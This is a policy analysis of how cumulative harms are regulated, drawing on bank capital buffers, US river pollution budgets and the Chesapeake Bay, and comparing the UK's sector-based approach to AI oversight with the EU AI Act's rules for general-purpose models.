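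Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues compared 119 countries between 2000 and 2013 and found that credit grew more slowly where governments used more macroprudential tools. The link was weaker in countries with open and sophisticated financial systems, where borrowers can more easily find a lender that the rules don't cover. After Britain cut its countercyclical capital buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020, its banks kept lending through the pandemic, but the government was also guaranteeing many of the loans.

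These tools still depend on people being willing to use them when nothing seems wrong. In June 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could create a credit "sugar high" (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Barr*). In September, US bank regulators briefed FSOC on their plans to simplify supervision. At the same meeting, Treasury staff said the financial system remained resilient (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026). The staff may be right, but regulators could have said much the same in 2006, shortly before the financial crisis.

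### Four jobs for environmental law

Banks at least report their debts in money. Environmental regulators often have to decide what to measure before they can add anything up. Nelson (2025), in *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law*, argues that laws on accumulating damage have four functions:

1. *Conceptualisation.* Define what the law is protecting and how much change is acceptable.
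2. *Information.* Collect comparable data on its condition and on everything that affects it.
3. *Intervention.* Change the behaviour of those who contribute to the damage, including those who each contribute very little.
4. *Coordination.* Get governments, agencies and other groups to work together on the other three.

The last three largely overlap with the four conditions of control. The first is an addition, needed because a regulator cannot be held responsible for a total until someone has decided what to include in it. Nelson stresses that this decision is partly a choice about values. People who value a desert oasis as a habitat for fish may accept more or less change to it than people who consider it sacred, and science cannot tell them which view to take.

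Gathering information is difficult partly because of *shifting baselines*, in which people judge change against the conditions they remember, so slow damage comes to look normal. If a fish stock shrinks by 2% a year, a fisher sees it fall by about 40% over a 25-year career. The next fisher takes that lower level as normal and also sees a fall of about 40%. After three careers the stock is down by 78%, but no fisher has seen it fall by more than about 40%. Researchers have found shifting baselines among fishers in Indonesia, Mexico and Tanzania.

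Long-term records would correct these memories, but they cost money every year and rarely win votes. Agencies also collect data in incompatible forms, companies claim theirs as trade secrets, and often no institution is responsible for combining the data.

Nelson points out that even if several governments agreed on what to protect, monitored it well and shared everything they learned, they could still fail because none of them had the authority to stop the damage.

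Researchers disagree about how much formal law can do. Judge and Elahi argue in *Regulation fit-for-complexity* that it is unlikely to cope with complex systems, because laws need clear causes and predictable effects. They expect regulators to rely more on influence, coalitions and shared data. Nelson agrees that rules are only part of the answer, but thinks cooperation is unlikely to arise by itself among many polluters with conflicting interests. American rivers provide a rough test, because federal law requires some polluters to cut their pollution but leaves cuts mostly voluntary for others.

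### A pollution budget for a river

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 requires factories and sewage works to have permits for what they discharge into rivers. If a river is still too dirty, the state must calculate a *total maximum daily load*, the largest amount of a pollutant that the river can receive and still meet its water quality standard. The state then divides that total among the sources.

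Suppose a river can take 100 kg of phosphorus a day but receives 160 kg: 60 from sewage works, 90 from farms and 10 from natural sources. The state might divide the 100 kg like this:

| Source | Now (kg a day) | Budget (kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage works | 60 | 30 |
| Farms | 90 | 50 |
| Natural sources | 10 | 10 |
| Margin for error | – | 10 |
| Total | 160 | 100 |

The state can enforce the sewage works' share by tightening their permits. But the Clean Water Act does not require permits for most of the fertiliser and manure that rain washes off fields, so farmers' cuts are largely voluntary unless state law requires them. If the sewage works met their target and the farms changed nothing, the river would still receive 130 kg a day. Even closing the sewage works would only reduce that to 100 kg, with no margin for error.

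States and the EPA did little about these budgets until environmental groups began suing them in the 1980s. States have since written tens of thousands. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed the state officials responsible for a sample of older budgets. They reported that 83% of the budgets had met their targets for sources with permits, but only 20% had met their targets for other sources, such as farms. The auditors concluded that the country was unlikely to reach the Clean Water Act's goals unless Congress changed its approach to these other sources. Runoff is harder to measure and control than discharge from a pipe, so the lack of legal power probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

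The largest pollution budget covers Chesapeake Bay, which receives water from six states and Washington, DC. In 2010 the EPA set yearly limits on nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment for the whole bay and divided them among the states, which had until 2025 to put the necessary measures in place. Farming groups sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the plan. Sewage works met their targets about a decade early. But by 2024 the measures in place were enough to achieve only about 60% of the planned nitrogen cut, and most of the remaining cuts had to come from farms. The states have since extended the deadline to 2040.

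The budget has still made the bay cleaner than it would have been, despite population growth around it, and people can see how much pollution remains and where it comes from. The EPA also had some leverage over states that fell behind, since it could tighten permits for their sewage works or withhold grants, but this could not make up for its lack of power over farms.

### The Seven County decision

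Governments can also consider accumulated damage before they approve a new project. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, though agencies do not have to choose the least harmful option. For decades, federal regulations required these studies to include the combined effect of "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

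In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court narrowed what courts can demand of these studies. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from a remote part of Utah. The federal railway regulator had written a 3,600-page study, but an appeals court found that the regulator should have looked harder at the extra drilling the line would encourage and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. All eight justices who took part disagreed with the appeals court. The majority held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that courts should defer to its judgement about how far a study should extend.

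The Court had a reasonable argument. The railway regulator has no authority over oil wells or refineries, and long reviews also delay projects that would help the environment, such as power lines for wind farms. But if the railway, drilling and refinery regulators each study only their own part, nobody may ever study the combined effects. The decision allows agencies to look further if they choose, but they have less reason to do so since the White House withdrew the regulations on combined effects in 2025.

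### Kasirzadeh's linked monitors

Kasirzadeh proposes a system for AI that resembles financial oversight. Bodies in a network would each monitor AI's effects in one sector and share data on emerging patterns of risk. Like financial regulators tracking systemic risk, they would need to detect when disruptions in different sectors were together approaching a critical threshold. A central authority would separately oversee the development of the most advanced AI, with international monitoring and emergency plans, because a sudden catastrophe would leave no time for gradual detection.

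Judge and Elahi describe a power cut in Britain in August 2019 that shows what sharing could add. Lightning struck the transmission network, which responded as designed and cut off more than a million customers for about 45 minutes. But the disturbance also tripped the control systems of 60 commuter trains. Technicians had to restart half of the trains in person, and railway companies cancelled 371 services. Anyone monitoring only electricity could have judged the response a success.

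Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulating effects may be too complex to track, and replies that recognising the complexity helps researchers decide what to monitor. Kasirzadeh also recommends computer simulations of how the risks interact, but leaves the critical threshold for later work, suggesting that regulators set it using historical precedent, risk assessments and expert opinion, and revise it as conditions change.

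The proposal mainly covers information and coordination, and covers who could intervene in much less detail. The record in finance suggests this is a serious omission. The ESRB warned the same countries twice about their housing markets but had no power to tighten their mortgage rules. Sector monitors for AI would have the same problem if a harm came from a model developer they had no power over.

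### What could regulators add up for AI?

A limit on AI's gradual harms would need a measure that does the job of kilograms of phosphorus. Different harms would need different ones.

| Harm | Possible measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a shared model | Share of essential services that would stop if one developer's model failed | Firms may not know which models their suppliers use |
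| Loss of skills | Regular tests of professionals working without AI | Tests take time away from work, and may miss the skills that matter in an emergency |
| Loneliness | Surveys of loneliness and of time spent with other people | AI is only one of many causes |
| Fewer jobs for young people | Employment in occupations exposed to AI, compared with others | The gap cannot show whether people found good jobs elsewhere |

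Dependence on a shared model looks like the best place to start, because regulators can count it without proving that it has harmed anyone. Financial regulators already do something similar. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology suppliers, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, as critical to the financial sector, which lets the supervisors inspect them. A hospital regulator could keep a similar list, and somebody would then have to combine the two lists.

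Loneliness would be much harder to divide into shares than phosphorus pollution. A kilogram of phosphorus does the same damage whether it comes from a farm or a sewage works, but no chatbot company could work out how much of a country's loneliness it had caused. The countercyclical buffer avoids this problem because regulators raise it for every bank without deciding how much each one contributed to the boom. Similarly, a fall in doctors' test scores could trigger a requirement for every hospital to have its doctors handle more cases without AI. This would work only if the law gave the hospital regulator that power in advance.

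The limit is a political choice because it depends on how much harm people will accept in return for AI's benefits. An elected legislature is the natural body to set the goal, and it can leave the exact figure to experts. Britain does this for finance. Parliament gave the Financial Policy Committee its objectives, the Treasury advises it each year on the government's economic policy, and the committee sets the capital buffer.

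In July 2026, Treasury staff briefed FSOC on AI's implications for labour and capital markets. But FSOC's remit is financial stability, so it could respond if job losses from AI led to widespread mortgage defaults, but not merely because young people were struggling to start careers.

Whoever sets the limits will need a baseline, and some baselines are already disappearing. Students who started medical school in 2023 have had chatbots available throughout their training. If hospitals wait another ten years to test how well young doctors diagnose without AI, they may find very few who learned to diagnose without it.

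## Why do some argue that AI should be left to sector regulators?

Much of the case for sector regulators is that the harm AI does depends largely on what people use it for, and that the officials who know most about each use already work for the bodies that oversee it. A hospital regulator, for example, can test how well doctors diagnose without AI even if there is no law about AI. The test requires an understanding of medicine, which a regulator of AI models would have to learn or borrow.

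### Why a model makes a poor target

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make the argument carefully in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They compare general-purpose models with *task-specific AI*, which a developer builds for one job, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. They find four differences that matter for regulation.

One reason is that some AI models can do many different tasks. Task-specific systems mostly help somebody make a decision. The worry is much the same whether the decision concerns a job, a loan or a flat. The system may treat people unfairly, and they may never learn why it turned them down. A single set of rules can therefore cover all of these systems, and Colorado passed such a law in 2024. A general-purpose model can rank job applicants too, but it can also write bedtime stories, legal briefs and computer code.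 The story may be unsuitable for children, the brief may cite a case that doesn't exist, and the code may let in hackers. These problems have little in common except the model, so it is harder to cover them with a single set of rules.

Rules aimed at AI models tend to rely on technical measurements, such as how much computing power a developer used to train the model. Wang and colleagues call such rules broad in scope but shallow in substance. A threshold for computing power could cover a harmless climate model and miss a cheap bot that spreads lies.

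General-purpose models are also harder to test. To test software that predicts loan repayments, an evaluator can hold back some past loans, run the software on them, and count the wrong predictions. Another evaluator with the same data should get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators often give it exam-style questions. The score is a weak guide to how the model will perform in a particular clinic or bank, especially since customers can change its behaviour with instructions or further training. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that testing a model before release can show where it will do harm. They criticise a California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, for depending on such tests.

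General-purpose AI also raises problems in areas of law that task-specific AI barely touched, including copyright, defamation and biological weapons. Copyright lawyers have spent decades working out what counts as copying, while specialists in biological weapons try to restrict access to dangerous materials before anyone is hurt. A method that suits one group may fail for the other, and Wang and colleagues fear that a single AI policy would push both groups of experts aside.

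The fourth difference is the number of companies between the developer and the person harmed. A developer may sell a model to a software firm, which retrains it on medical records and sells the result to a hospital. Courts generally hold companies liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and the developer can foresee few of the uses its customers will find. Investigators can usually examine a car's failed brakes separately from the car, but once a firm has retrained a model, nobody can cleanly separate the developer's work from the firm's. Wang and colleagues don't think this excuses developers, who are few and have great power over the companies that depend on them.

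They mainly recommend regulating what people do with AI and what happens as a result. This doesn't always require a sector regulator, since a regulator that covers all sectors can enforce a ban on discrimination in hiring.

The argument for sector regulators is strongest for harms that differ from one use to the next. Some features of a model, however, matter to almost every customer, such as whether its developer changes it without warning. A broad rule requiring notice of major changes would help both hospitals and banks. Regulating by use also requires someone to have power over the use, but a general chatbot can give medical advice even if its developer never offered it for that purpose.

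### When rules for the technology make sense

Rules about a technology can also push companies towards a substitute that is no safer. Wang and colleagues cite EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA, a way of combining genetic material from different sources. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry comparable or greater risks.

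Wang and colleagues still accept rules for a specific technology if three conditions hold:

1. Rules that target the harm, whatever technology causes it, are clearly impractical.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and it results from the technology itself.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it might do.

Nuclear power meets the first condition, because punishing the operator after a meltdown would be too late. Software that makes sexual images of real people without their consent may also meet it. The software works in seconds, and the images can spread faster than victims can get them removed, so a rule might require image generators to block such requests.

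AI's help with biological weapons may also qualify, but Wang and colleagues want regulators to examine every step an attack would require before singling out AI. An attacker needs an idea, scientific knowledge, biological materials, a laboratory and time. AI may supply much of the knowledge and save some of the time. A rule that makes suppliers screen their customers could remain effective if the attacker still needs to get materials from them, but AI could defeat a safeguard that relies on keeping dangerous methods out of scientific journals.

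The three conditions suit sudden disasters better than gradual harms. Loneliness would probably not meet the second, because AI is only one of its causes and the measured effect on each person is small. A harm that is mild everywhere would seldom justify a rule under these conditions, even if the total harm were large. Dependence on a shared model is more likely to meet them, because it results directly from how companies build and sell AI, and no sector regulator can see all of it.

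### The case for several regulators

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic new policies.

They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and deciding to use them. A laboratory may make a breakthrough overnight, but a hospital still has to find out whether the resulting product works. One company's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is little help when the doctor hasn't yet noticed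 the problem. Mistakes like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators such as the FDA slow adoption further.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators to one. More broadly, they favor *resilience*, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, over policies that concentrate control of AI in a few hands. A single regulator raises a similar worry to a single AI model. If the regulator misjudges a danger, the whole economy is exposed to the same mistake, whereas several regulators can try different rules and copy the ones that work.

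They also expect existing regulators to respond as new dangers appear. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and automated trading is thought to have contributed. Financial regulators then tightened the rules that pause trading when prices move too sharply. They could do this without a separate regulator for algorithms because they already had power over the stock exchanges.

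But the crash was sudden and happened within one industry. The essay's own list of social harms is very different and includes entrenched discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, loss of trust, the decline of the free press and mass surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these more important than the catastrophes that worry many AI researchers, at least if AI turns out to be a normal technology. An equality commission can act on discrimination and a data protection authority on surveillance, but no regulator is in charge of social trust. Much of the list could go unaddressed even if every regulator did its job well.

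### Is adoption slow enough?

Slow adoption is meant to give institutions time to adapt. The essay cites an August 2024 survey in which generative AI accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of US working hours. Two years later, Harvard's tracker put the share at 5.3%. That is between about 1.5 and 10 times the earlier share, but people still do almost 95% of their work without generative AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a company can release a product to everyone at once without changing how people work. OpenAI's experience supports this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had been using its reasoning models on a given day, although the models had been available to them for about six months. AI systems have improved greatly since the essay came out, but its argument doesn't depend on slow technical progress.

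Adoption by firms looks faster. The Census Bureau's figure for the share of US businesses using AI rose by 5.2 percentage points in the six months to November 2026, to 25%. At that pace it would pass half in the spring of 2029. This projection is rough, and a firm that uses AI once a fortnight may hardly depend on it. But even the quickest of the main legal responses to electricity took eight years, so adoption can outpace the law even when it is slow by historical standards.

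Having more time to respond to a harm also helps only if somebody acts, as the long delays over coal smoke and American privacy law show. A harm that builds up slowly may attract less attention.

The strongest objection is that people can use AI without waiting for the institutions that serve them to adopt it. The FDA can slow a hospital's use of diagnostic software, but not a patient's use of a chatbot at home. Sheldon Mills, an executive director of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), says more than a quarter of British consumers already trust chatbots for financial advice (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). Caution within a regulated industry may even encourage people to use outside chatbots, since a bank that limits what its chatbot will discuss gives customers a reason to try another one.

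### How Britain divides the work

Britain is a good test of the sectoral approach because its government chose it deliberately. In March 2023 it published five principles for regulators to apply to AI:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and get it put right

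The principles had no legal force of their own. Each regulator was to interpret them for its own field using its existing powers. A financial regulator might take fairness to mean equal access to credit, while a medical regulator might take it to mean that a device works equally well on dark and light skin.

The government recognised that somebody had to look across the whole economy, so it set up a central function in its science department to monitor risks, look for gaps between regulators and assess how well the principles were working. It also relied on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the competition, data protection and communications regulators founded in 2020 and the FCA joined in 2021. Members of the forum share research and try to give companies consistent advice, but the forum cannot overrule them. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators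 build expertise in AI, which would have been less than £800,000 each if divided equally among 13 regulators.

That May, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a committee of MPs, concluded that sectoral regulation was the right approach, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The main regulators had told the committee they were well placed to deal with AI in their own fields, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, an analysis by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. But the committee said in its report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), that success would depend on regulators' powers, resources and coordination. It also welcomed a government plan to check whether regulators needed new powers.

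### What later inquiries found

Regulators sounded less confident two years later. At a parliamentary hearing in February 2026, officials from the equality, data protection and communications regulators warned that they risked falling behind without more money and better coordination, Computer Weekly reported. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the equality commission, called resources the greatest hurdle. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that involve AI, and none is dedicated to it.

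More money would not fix every problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that has long criticised the government's approach, found in 2023 that large parts of the economy had no regulator able to apply the principles fully. One example was recruitment, where British employers must obey discrimination and data protection law but no regulator routinely inspects how they choose staff. Michael Birtwistle of the institute told MPs and peers in October 2025 that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", Computer Weekly reported.

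The hearings led to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September. The committee concluded that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", so people may be harmed and have nowhere to seek a remedy. It also found that developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their models, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent the harm. It called for an AI law and a new regulator. The government's reply was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

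A second inquiry looked at the most advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards. For example, no law requires developers to report incidents, and no public body has the power to halt a model's release. The government's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only if the developer agrees. It is not a regulator and cannot make developers act on the results.

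Some of these failures can be fixed. The equality commission already has powers over discrimination and could use them more often if it could afford more investigators. Other failures are structural, including the lack of any power to stop a release and developers' ability to pass on liability, which comes from the law.

Parliamentary committees tend to hear from people who want something to change, and listing the powers that regulators lack doesn't show how much harm those powers would have prevented. But some of the criticism came from the regulators on whom the approach depends, which makes it harder to dismiss.

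### Chatbots that give financial advice

Financial regulation should be one of the easier cases for the sectoral approach. The FCA is large and experienced, and has been unusually active on AI. In January 2026 its board asked Mills to study how AI might change personal finance by 2030, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). When Mills reported in July, the first of seven recommendations was to secure and adapt the "regulatory perimeter", the boundary around the activities the FCA regulates. Mills also urged a review of whether general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini should themselves be regulated.

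Suppose a 58-year-old asks whether to cash in a pension to pay off a mortgage. A customer who gets bad advice from a regulated adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation. The customer normally has no such right if the same advice comes from a general-purpose chatbot, and many people don't realise this. Law firm TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* notes that a chatbot can narrow people's options or recommend a course of action without being part of a traditional financial relationship. Regulated firms may also be at a disadvantage, because they have duties to their customers that AI companies avoid.

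The FCA cannot close this gap itself, because the Treasury and Parliament decide which activities it regulates. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system, which puts the supplier's services to financial firms under the financial regulators' oversight. A developer whose model ran inside many banks could qualify. But designation would not cover the advice that savers get directly from the same developer's chatbot.

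According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, the review considered the existing framework broadly sound, though likely to come under strain as AI acts more independently. Mills did not call for an end to sectoral regulation. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, defended the regulator's reliance on general principles in International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*. One requires firms to try to secure good outcomes for their customers, and another holds named executives responsible for their part of the business. Both can apply to new technology without new rules.

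According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the FCA will review its perimeter within three to six months of the report, which means by early January 2027. If the government then extends the perimeter to cover financial advice from general chatbots, Britain will have closed a structural gap within the sectoral system. Critics could fairly reply that the other regulators would have to do the same, one field at a time.

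### The business secretary's defence

In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended the government's decision not to pass a general AI law. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, according to a Press Association report, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). Reynolds argued that domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI. He said such a law could also cut Britain off from the newest models, Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he pointed to Britain's existing sector-based oversight and called compulsory independent checks before a model's release "counter-productive".

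The concern about access is reasonable. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and Britain is a small part of their market. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation. But a country can also lose access to AI without passing an AI law. Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law against ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about a month, until it had made some of the changes the authority wanted.

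Reynolds also focuses mostly on rules for developers, and doesn't show that sector regulators can control harms that build up across the economy. A company might well refuse to submit its unreleased models to British inspectors, but it would have little reason to leave Britain just because officials were counting how many hospitals and banks relied on it.

The government has not ruled out further regulation. A spokesperson said in September that ministers should not assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to the business committee's chair that month that the government was keeping all possible interventions under consideration. The letter, which Parliament published, gives no timetable (Narayan, 2026).

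### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Many other governments regulate AI through existing institutions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries that have no company developing the most advanced models. Of the 101 laws, guidelines and strategies in the study, 25 were sectoral, and these came from ten of the twenty jurisdictions.

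Four in five of the bodies that regulate AI had mandates that predated general-purpose AI. Where legal duties exist, they usually fall on firms that use AI or put it into products, because existing regulators already supervised those firms. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. Only 22% of the provisions they studied were in binding law.

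Governments may choose sector regulators for reasons other than thinking they work best. A country with no major developer may regulate how people use AI because it has little power over how companies build it. Using existing bodies is also quicker than creating new ones. The survey measures what the rules require, so it cannot show whether people in the ten jurisdictions with sectoral instruments are any safer.

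Schwab and colleagues found no way of combining related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. This matters for gradual risk because a faulty model could harm a few people in each of ten industries without anyone having to report it. An earlier comparison found the same omission in the EU AI Act and in California's law on advanced AI, so AI-specific rules don't necessarily solve the problem.

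### Does coordination make anyone responsible for the total?

Defenders of sector regulation can answer that regulators talk to each other. But a House of Lords committee called the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum "a small step" in 2021 and said overall coordination was still lacking, according to IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*. The forum has four members, so among thirteen regulators it connects six of the 78 possible pairs. Other regulators can agree to share information themselves, but a harm that falls partly on schools and partly on hospitals is still mostly outside the forum's work.

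Bringing all 13 into the forum would improve the second condition of control, the ability to observe a harm, but would not meet the fourth. Each member would still answer for its own field, and none would have to reduce a harm in that field when the total across all fields was too high. The regulatory commons would remain, because no agency would have more reason to act first.

A stronger proposal, which a peer urged in a June 2026 debate, is to make the 2023 principles legally binding (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This would help if a regulator was ignoring AI. But each regulator's duty would still cover only its own sector, so thirteen regulators could all comply and still leave the total risk across sectors uncontrolled.

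The central function came closest to meeting the fourth condition, because its job was to assess risks across the economy. But it could only advise, and the human rights committee's finding that nobody coordinates AI regulation suggests it never became responsible for the result. Mills's second recommendation, for stronger coordination and oversight across the system, addresses the same weakness from within finance.

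Parliament could meet the fourth condition without replacing sector regulators. It could require one body to estimate the total of a particular harm, such as dependence on a shared model, and require every relevant regulator to act on its recommendations or explain publicly why not. The European Systemic Risk Board's experience with housing suggests this would not be enough, so the body would also need some power to give orders, as the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has. Hospital inspectors would still decide how doctors should practise without AI, but they could no longer leave responsibility for the total to others.

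## What would a regulator for AI as a whole add, and would it reach gradual harms?

A body that could give orders to sector regulators might control how hospitals and banks use AI, but it would have no power over the companies that build the models. A regulator for AI as a whole would regulate those companies first. The European Union already has one, the AI Office, within the European Commission. The United States has a handful of state laws and several competing proposals.

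### Scarce experts and a few developers

Few people can properly test an advanced AI model, and AI developers pay them well. *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (MacCarthy, 2023) describes the case for bringing together in one agency the testers who are willing to work for a government. The agency would need great skill in machine learning but little knowledge of banking or medicine, and it could lend its expertise to regulators in those fields. MacCarthy does not want a regulator of digital platforms to take on this job.

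The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for advanced models wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 staff. Thirteen British regulators have responsibilities that involve AI, and dividing 100 staff equally among them would give each fewer than eight.

A central regulator would also have few companies to watch. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the same experts assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to follow the EU's strictest rules for models.

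Correcting a model can be much quicker than correcting its users one by one. Suppose 3,000 employers screen applicants with software built on one model, and the model marks down anyone over 50. An equality commission that investigates 30 employers a year would need a century to reach them all, but the developer could fix the fault in one update. This works only while the developer controls the model, because if it has published the model for download, old copies stay in use. An update can also help some customers and hurt others. For example, making a model more cautious about drug doses could make it less useful to a paramedic.

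A government could in principle fix the shortage of experts by paying for 13 good teams. Sector regulators' lack of power over developers is a better reason for a new law, because more funding would not fix it.

A country can also have its regulators share tools without creating a new regulator. In 2023, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described how China wrote separate rules for recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content but required developers under both to file details in a single registry. The think tank concluded that neither rules for AI as a whole nor rules for particular uses can work alone.

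### The EU AI Act's two sets of rules

The AI Act has one set of rules for uses of AI and another for general-purpose models.

The rules for each use depend on its risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. "High-risk" uses are legal but come with duties. They include sorting CVs, marking exams, deciding who gets a loan, and controlling the safety of products such as surgical robots. The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most other uses have light duties or none.

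The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July and moved the date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that has put a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the duties. The Clean Air Act made a similar exception for old power stations, but companies probably redesign software more often than power stations, so this exemption should matter less.

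The AI Act's rules for models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce the risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

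### What counts as a systemic risk?

The AI Act gives "systemic risk" a narrower meaning than usual in one respect and a broader one in another. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, break the Act's definition into three essential features:

1. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
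2. It has a significant impact on the EU market. The Act counts effects on health, safety, rights or society as a whole.
3. The impact can spread at scale through the companies that build on the model and use it.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Researchers often estimate the training calculations for a language model as six times the number of its adjustable values, or parameters, times the number of word fragments it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters that learned from 10 trillion fragments would be just over the line:

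6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The code's drafters warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update it and to focus on risks specific to the most advanced models. That narrow focus would suit a small office with few experts, but it would leave out harms that ordinary models can cause.

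The code is voluntary, and it gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign it must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, using a longer list that includes public mental health, economic security and concentration of power. They therefore have to consider dependence on AI companions, the loss of entry-level work and the growing power of a few companies. But they have to treat each of these as a systemic risk only if it has the three essential features.

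Early drafts of the code required every developer to assess risks to fundamental rights. Gilbert + Tobin report that the drafters moved these risks to the longer list because developers cannot know all the ways other companies will use a model, so those companies should be responsible. The same reasoning would excuse developers from responsibility for most gradual harms.

For each systemic risk, the developer imagines how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable, using criteria that the developer writes and must justify to the AI Office. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete this process before releasing the model and monitor the model afterwards.

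### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand safeguards, restrict a model or withdraw it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission will investigate. The Commission can ask for the same access to a model as the developer's employees have, including access to the model's internal values. It can appoint independent experts to test the model and require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the experts tried. The FAA had far less insight into MCAS before the first 737 MAX crash.

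In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do this, it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A harm that grows by 2% a year would rarely be urgent in any particular month, even if it eventually became severe.

The AI Office's powers extend to some products too. Under the Omnibus, it is generally the sole supervisor of an AI system if the system and its underlying model were built by the same company or corporate group. It would therefore oversee both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT. If a start-up builds a companion app on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the app and the AI Office supervises the model. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists exceptions, such as regulated products and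 some uses by banks and the police, for which other authorities remain responsible.

### Machinery returns to its own law

While British committees were calling for a cross-sector AI law, the EU moved part of its AI Act back towards sector regulation. The Act originally applied directly to AI in machinery, medical devices, toys and several other products. For cars and aircraft, it instead required the EU to add similar rules to the existing laws for those products.

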